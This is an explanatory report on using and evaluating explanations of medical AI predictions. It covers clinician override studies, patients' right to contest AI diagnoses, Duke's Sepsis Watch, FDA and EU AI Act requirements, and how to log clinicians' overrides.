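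Researchers could adapt the heart-attack simulation to fill the gap. They would replace the family doctor's opinion with a model's prediction, correct in some cases and wrong in others. In each wrong case, they would give the actor playing the patient a fact that exposed the error. They would then randomly assign doctors to take the history before seeing the prediction, to take it afterward, or to decide from the record alone. In the other cases, they would measure how often doctors overturned a correct prediction because of the conversation.

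Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. In the invented example, the two kinds of conversation leave 42% and 54% of the wrong predictions uncaught. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 270 consultations with wrong predictions per group, and more if each doctor saw several patients.

### Contesting a prediction

In a consultation, the doctor decides whether to take an objection seriously. Some ethicists argue that patients should have a right to challenge a prediction even if the doctor disagrees with them. Patients seem to want such a right. Participants in the focus groups in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to dispute an AI system's recommendations and correct its mistakes.

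Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, base their argument on people's right to protect themselves from harm. Regulators can reduce a model's errors but not eliminate them, because data are never complete or perfectly accurate. It would also be wrong to ban a model for being imperfect if it already did as well as the average doctor. Some patients will therefore receive wrong diagnoses from lawful, well-made systems, and Ploug and Holm argue that these patients need a way to protect themselves.

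Patients can already refuse consent, but Ploug and Holm consider this inadequate. A patient who refuses avoids the consequences of a wrong diagnosis but doesn't correct it, and loses the benefits of the model. As models improve, more patients will be tempted to give up the protection of refusing to get those benefits. A second opinion lets patients keep the benefits and still have the diagnosis checked. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that a right to refuse means little unless the hospital can offer a reasonable alternative without AI.

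The main practical objection is that second opinions take time and money. At present, patients can generally get one only for treatment that isn't urgent. Ploug and Holm reply that a second AI system could provide the second opinion, which might be fast enough for emergencies. They require the second system to be independent, but this is hard to achieve. Two models trained on the Bradford records would share any gaps in them, and both would use the same mistyped weight, so their agreement would reassure the patient without being good evidence that they were right.

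Disagreement between two models would be more informative, but it would not show which was right. In the ovarian-tumour study, equally good models often gave very different risks for the same woman, so patients who asked for a second AI opinion could often get a conflicting one. Someone would then have to resolve the conflict with a new examination or test, such as a week of blood-pressure readings.

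Ploug and Holm argue in *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* that a patient's right to contest should determine how transparent a medical AI system has to be. A patient who wants to challenge a prediction needs the hospital to explain the prediction's limits, which data it was based on, and who can review it.

The law provides only part of this. The GDPR's safeguards for solely automated decisions include the rights to express a view and contest the decision, but *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* points out that nobody is obliged to act on the view expressed. In the UK, patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* finds it less clear whether they can stop a hospital from using AI to analyse their tissue samples.

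Even a strong legal right would mainly help people who knew about the prediction and felt able to challenge it. Many patients who find a mistake in their notes stay silent, and a patient with a false low-risk label may never learn there was anything to contest. A hospital can cover some of these cases by arranging the review itself, without waiting for the patient to ask. Di Palma and colleagues recommend that when a clinician and a system disagree and the stakes are high enough, the clinician should seek a second opinion or use another method.

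## Putting explanations into clinical use

A hospital with a model has to decide how much protection to expect from the explanations. In a safety case, this is an explanation's safety credit, the amount by which it lowers the estimated risk. Too much credit is dangerous because it can lead the hospital to accept a less accurate model or drop another safeguard.

### Validation against explanation

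Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods can't reliably justify an individual prediction. Doctors looking at a heat map have to guess what the model detected, and they tend to guess whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that explanations help developers debug and audit models. To protect patients, they recommend thorough validation by comparing predictions with known outcomes, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

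*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) points out that doctors already act on blood tests without knowing exactly how the laboratory produced the result. They trust the tests because they know how often each one misses a disease or raises a false alarm, and because regulators check that the tests are reliable.

Validation describes how a model performs on average, which limits its use to a doctor treating one patient. In the ovarian-tumour study, models that performed about equally well on average gave the same woman very different risks, and validation could not have shown which was right for her. An explanation can help here only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, heat maps for false findings at the training hospital were about as concentrated as those for correct ones.

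Validation can also measure how well a model works for particular groups of patients. The Epic Sepsis Model caught only about a third of sepsis cases among patients under 34 in Boston. A doctor who knows this has good reason not to be reassured when a feverish 25-year-old triggers no alert. Without an alert, no explanation would appear on the screen to raise that doubt.

A hospital should therefore measure an explanation's safety benefit only by how many more errors clinicians catch with it than with the prediction alone, and should use the lower end of the confidence interval. In the respiratory-failure trial, the interval for the heat maps' effect with the biased model included a loss of accuracy, so the hospital would count no benefit. The wider literature can't replace such a test. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 53 studies dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of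 these, 38 reported benefits, but 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance.

Clinicians may want explanations even if explanations don't count as a safety measure. The Danish psychologists in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* valued seeing which answers counted for and against a prediction. They also wanted ongoing data on the model's performance, and they would rely on the model only for low-risk tasks such as screening patients before an interview.

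### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built confidence in a model without explaining its predictions. Every hour, the hospital's Sepsis Watch system uses a neural network to estimate the chance that an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. The developers thought explanations would add little, because experts disagree about how to define sepsis and the recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause.

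Sendak and colleagues, who built and evaluated the system, report that they instead trained the model on Duke's own records, tested it on later patients, and ran it for three months before launch without using it in care. Clinicians helped choose the alert threshold by reviewing patients' charts. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside safety board, and discussed turning the system off if care did not improve.

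They also gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet based on drug labels. It described the model's purpose and test results, warned against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and stated that high scores come without a rationale.

A specialist nurse watched the software's scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about every patient who was at high risk or already met the criteria for sepsis. The doctors never saw the software. Only 20% of alerts at the high-risk threshold were correct, so the nurse's check mattered. Doctors asked questions that the nurses could not answer from a risk score, so the nurses began, without being told to, to read each patient's record before calling, and in effect explained the patient's condition instead of the model's calculation.

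This takes staff time. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk. If reading the record and calling took five minutes per patient, nurses would spend an hour and 45 minutes a day on this work. The arrangement also doesn't help patients whom the model misses. The nurse reads the same record that the model used, so a false entry could lead both to the wrong conclusion.

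Sepsis Watch shows that a hospital can put an unexplained model into routine use with its staff's cooperation. It is much weaker evidence that patients benefited. Sendak and colleagues wrote before their trial had reported results. The review credits the system with better treatment, but the percentages it quotes are for care before the launch.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* measured outcomes for a different model. After two emergency departments introduced the model, the share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments rose by 5.0 percentage points, and deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 points. The study compared periods before and after the launch instead of randomising patients, so other changes in care could have contributed. Still, Ghassemi and colleagues want this kind of evidence, and a hospital can collect it whether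 or not its software explains its predictions.

### Making room for a second look

In the first step of the consultation procedure described earlier, the doctor notes an opinion before seeing the model's prediction. This takes only a few seconds, but the melanoma experiment found no clear gain in accuracy from it, and it can't work when the doctor comes to the patient because of an alert.

Software can push users to think about a prediction by making them wait for it, ask for it, or answer a question before they accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such designs with about 200 lay people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. People who had to decide first, wait, or click to see the suggestion followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and its explanation immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced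 over-reliance the most, so a hospital that chose by user ratings might reject the most effective one.

That experiment involved no clinicians, who may see many more prompts and learn to dismiss them. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke used pop-up warnings that appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the warnings. In the Boston hospitals, the Epic model flagged almost 4,500 stays at a threshold of 25. One 30-second prompt for each would take 37 hours, or about three and a half minutes for every true alert. That is a reasonable use of time if the prompt helps doctors tell true alerts from false ones, but a waste if they learn to click through it. Hospitals should save prompts for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

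A system could show explanations only when the model and the clinician disagree, which is when clinicians in the Toronto interviews most wanted reasons. Suppose a model is right for 850 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians judging alone are right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is right.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 680 | 120 |
| Clinician wrong | 170 | 30 |

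For a yes-or-no prediction, the model's prediction differs from the clinician's first judgement for 290 of 1,000 patients. If reading an explanation takes 30 seconds, showing it only for those 290 cuts the reading time from over eight hours to under two and a half. Recording the clinician's first judgement for all 1,000 patients, at ten seconds each, would use up almost half of the time saved.

The danger is that clinicians would never see an explanation for the 30 patients about whom they and the model are both wrong, and there would be more such patients if the same cases were hard for both. The model is also right in 170 of the 290 disagreements. If explanations persuaded clinicians to accept the model's answer every time, their accuracy would rise, but they would miss all 120 of the model's errors that they had caught on their own. The main experiments with clinicians did not test this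 arrangement separately, so a hospital should test it before relying on it.

**Training.** General familiarity with AI did not help clinicians choose better antidepressants, and the sleep professionals accepted many false suggestions even after practising with the software. Training would probably have to include the model's real mistakes, with immediate feedback on which predictions were wrong. Forty practice cases at the pace of the intensive-care prescribing experiment would take about an hour. If the model is right 85% of the time, a random forty would include only about six mistakes, so trainers should add more and tell clinicians they have done so.

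Training also has to continue after launch. The Duke team trained nurses individually during their shifts for the first two weeks and created a full-time post to support the staff. Clinicians may still have trusted the scores too much early in the pilot, but Sendak and colleagues found that they adjusted with experience. To adjust, clinicians need to find out what happened to their patients, which the Duke team encouraged by discussing individual cases at monthly meetings.

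### What US regulators expect

On 29 January 2026, the FDA issued its current guidance on which advisory software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, replacing a version from 6 January.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients and required data, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. This is to meet the condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown. Much of this resembles Duke's Model Facts sheet more than a chart of feature scores. Telling a doctor that a blood test is missing could be more useful than giving a precise score for the value the software filled in.

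The exemption does not cover many of the tools whose predictions researchers have tried to explain. Software that analyses medical images or signals generally remains a regulated device, as do tools for patients, according to the CITI Program, a training provider. Adding a heat map to a model that analyses X-rays therefore does not exempt the model.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now treats time pressure as a reason a clinician may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. This is sensible, given how little time doctors spent on explanations even in experiments. But the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical, so the developer of a tool for a busy ward can't be sure whether the decisions it supports would count.

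The main weakness of the condition is that it concerns what the software is "intended for", a phrase from the statute quoted by Hooper Lundy, another law firm. A developer can give clinicians everything they need for a review without showing that a review has ever helped a clinician catch an error. Strong and colleagues note that one of the FDA's transparency principles for regulated devices focuses on how the human and the AI perform together, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

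### What European law requires of makers and hospitals

Apart from patients' rights, the EU's AI Act gives duties to the makers of high-risk systems and to the hospitals that use them.

| Who | Main duties | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Design the system so that users can interpret its output. Supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight | 13 |
| Maker | Let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it | 14 |
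| Hospital | Follow the instructions. Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 26 |
| Hospital | Check that the input data it controls are suitable, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months | 26 |

The EU AI Act does not clearly require an explanation of every prediction. A system's instructions must describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker could argue that good validation data and a clear statement of the model's limits let a doctor interpret the output well enough without an explanation.

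None of these duties applies yet, because the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for medical devices. It also weakened a duty that already applies. Makers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge.

Makers also lack official standards defining adequate transparency and oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

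The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that makers of industrial machinery won an exemption in the May 2026 negotiations but medical device makers did not, which disappointed the trade body. But the EU is also debating the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform its medical device law. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. A hospital that signs a long contract now should write into it the duties it cares about.

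### The liability sink

Both sets of rules depend on a clinician who can review a prediction and reject it. This can make the clinician what Ryan and colleagues call a "liability sink", a person who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand well enough to question. Its counterpart is a "responsibility gap", in which the developers are hard to hold responsible because so many people contributed to the system and nobody could fully predict its behaviour.

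In the earlier example of an ethnic group missing from the Bradford records, the developers and the hospital both overlooked the gap before a doctor followed a low-risk label. If the patient then has a stroke, the doctor is the easiest person to blame because they made the last decision, although the developers and the hospital had more time and information to find the fault.

An explanation can make the doctor's legal position worse. If the doctor follows a wrong label, a lawyer can point out that they had an explanation on the screen, even if its feature scores gave no hint of the missing group. If the doctor overrides a correct label, the lawyer can ask why they ignored it. When the hospital records the explanation as a safeguard in its hazard log, the doctor becomes responsible for catching errors that nobody could detect from it.

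Ryan and colleagues reject some philosophers' view that responsibility gaps can be beneficial because they can spare individuals from unfair blame. They argue that people need to know what went wrong to prevent it from happening again. They recommend setting out in advance who is responsible for each task, from collecting the data to using the model, and including this in the safety case. For the missing group, the main control would then be the developers' check of who is in the database, with the doctor's review only a last resort. The Duke team took a similar approach with its motto "You build it, you own it", and kept a large monitor in its office showing the model's scores.

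For every hazard that a hospital relies on clinicians to control by reviewing the explanation, it can ask what the clinician would see if the hazard occurred. If the clinician would see nothing unusual, someone else has to control that hazard.

### Logging overrides

A hospital can find out whether an explanation works in practice by recording what clinicians do and whether the model was right. Each record needs the prediction, the clinician's first opinion (if any), whether the explanation appeared, whether anyone opened it, the final decision, the reason for any override, and the outcome.

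Following up only the overrides is misleading, even though there are fewer of them to check, as shown by the earlier invented example in which 150 of 1,000 predictions are wrong.

| What clinicians see | Overrides | Overrides where the model was wrong | Wrong predictions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 145 | 60 (41%) | 90 |
| With persuasive explanation | 70 | 36 (51%) | 114 |
| With doubt-raising explanation | 209 | 90 (43%) | 60 |

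With the persuasive explanation, clinicians miss the most errors, but the highest share of their overrides is justified, because they override only when they are fairly sure. A log of overrides omits the wrong predictions they accepted, so the hospital must also check a random sample of the predictions clinicians followed, including low-risk ones.

Outcomes can also be misleading because treatment may prevent the event the model predicted. When no later test gives a clear answer, experts can review the sampled cases without seeing the prediction or the clinician's decision.

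The log also needs a comparison group of clinicians who see predictions without explanations, because clinicians may catch more errors over time as they gain experience, or fewer if the hospital is short of staff. A hospital can assign clinicians to this group at random, which is easy to defend ethically while nobody knows whether the explanations help. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught takes about 400 wrong predictions per group. For a model that is right 85% of the time, that means about 2,700 predictions per group. The actual number would be higher because each clinician contributes several predictions and those responses aren't independent, so small clinics would have to pool their logs.

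These patterns should lead to action:

| Pattern, compared with predictions alone | What to do |
|---|---|
| Clinicians catch fewer errors | Remove the explanation, even if average accuracy has risen, unless the hospital shows it for another purpose and gives it no safety credit |
| Clinicians catch more errors but reject too many right predictions | Tell them how accurate the model is, revise the explanation, and remove it if the harm still outweighs the benefit |
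| No meaningful difference in a large enough sample | Withdraw the safety credit, and remove the explanation if it takes time |
| Clinicians rarely open the explanation | Withdraw the credit and find out why before paying for more training |
| Clinicians miss most errors of one kind, such as false low-risk labels | Add an independent check for those patients, such as a repeat measurement |
| Justified overrides keep citing the same fault | Repair the data or the model instead of leaving clinicians to correct it each time |

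The number of correct predictions clinicians can acceptably reject depends on the model's accuracy and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so the hospital has to set its limits for each use.

Clinicians will fill in the log honestly only if they don't expect it to be used against them. Ryan and colleagues recommend a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear of blame. If managers use the log to rank doctors by how often they disagree with the model, doctors will learn to agree with it, and the hospital will lose its best source of information about the model's mistakes. The hospital should also set its limits before it switches the explanation on, because the explanation will be harder to remove once staff are used to it.
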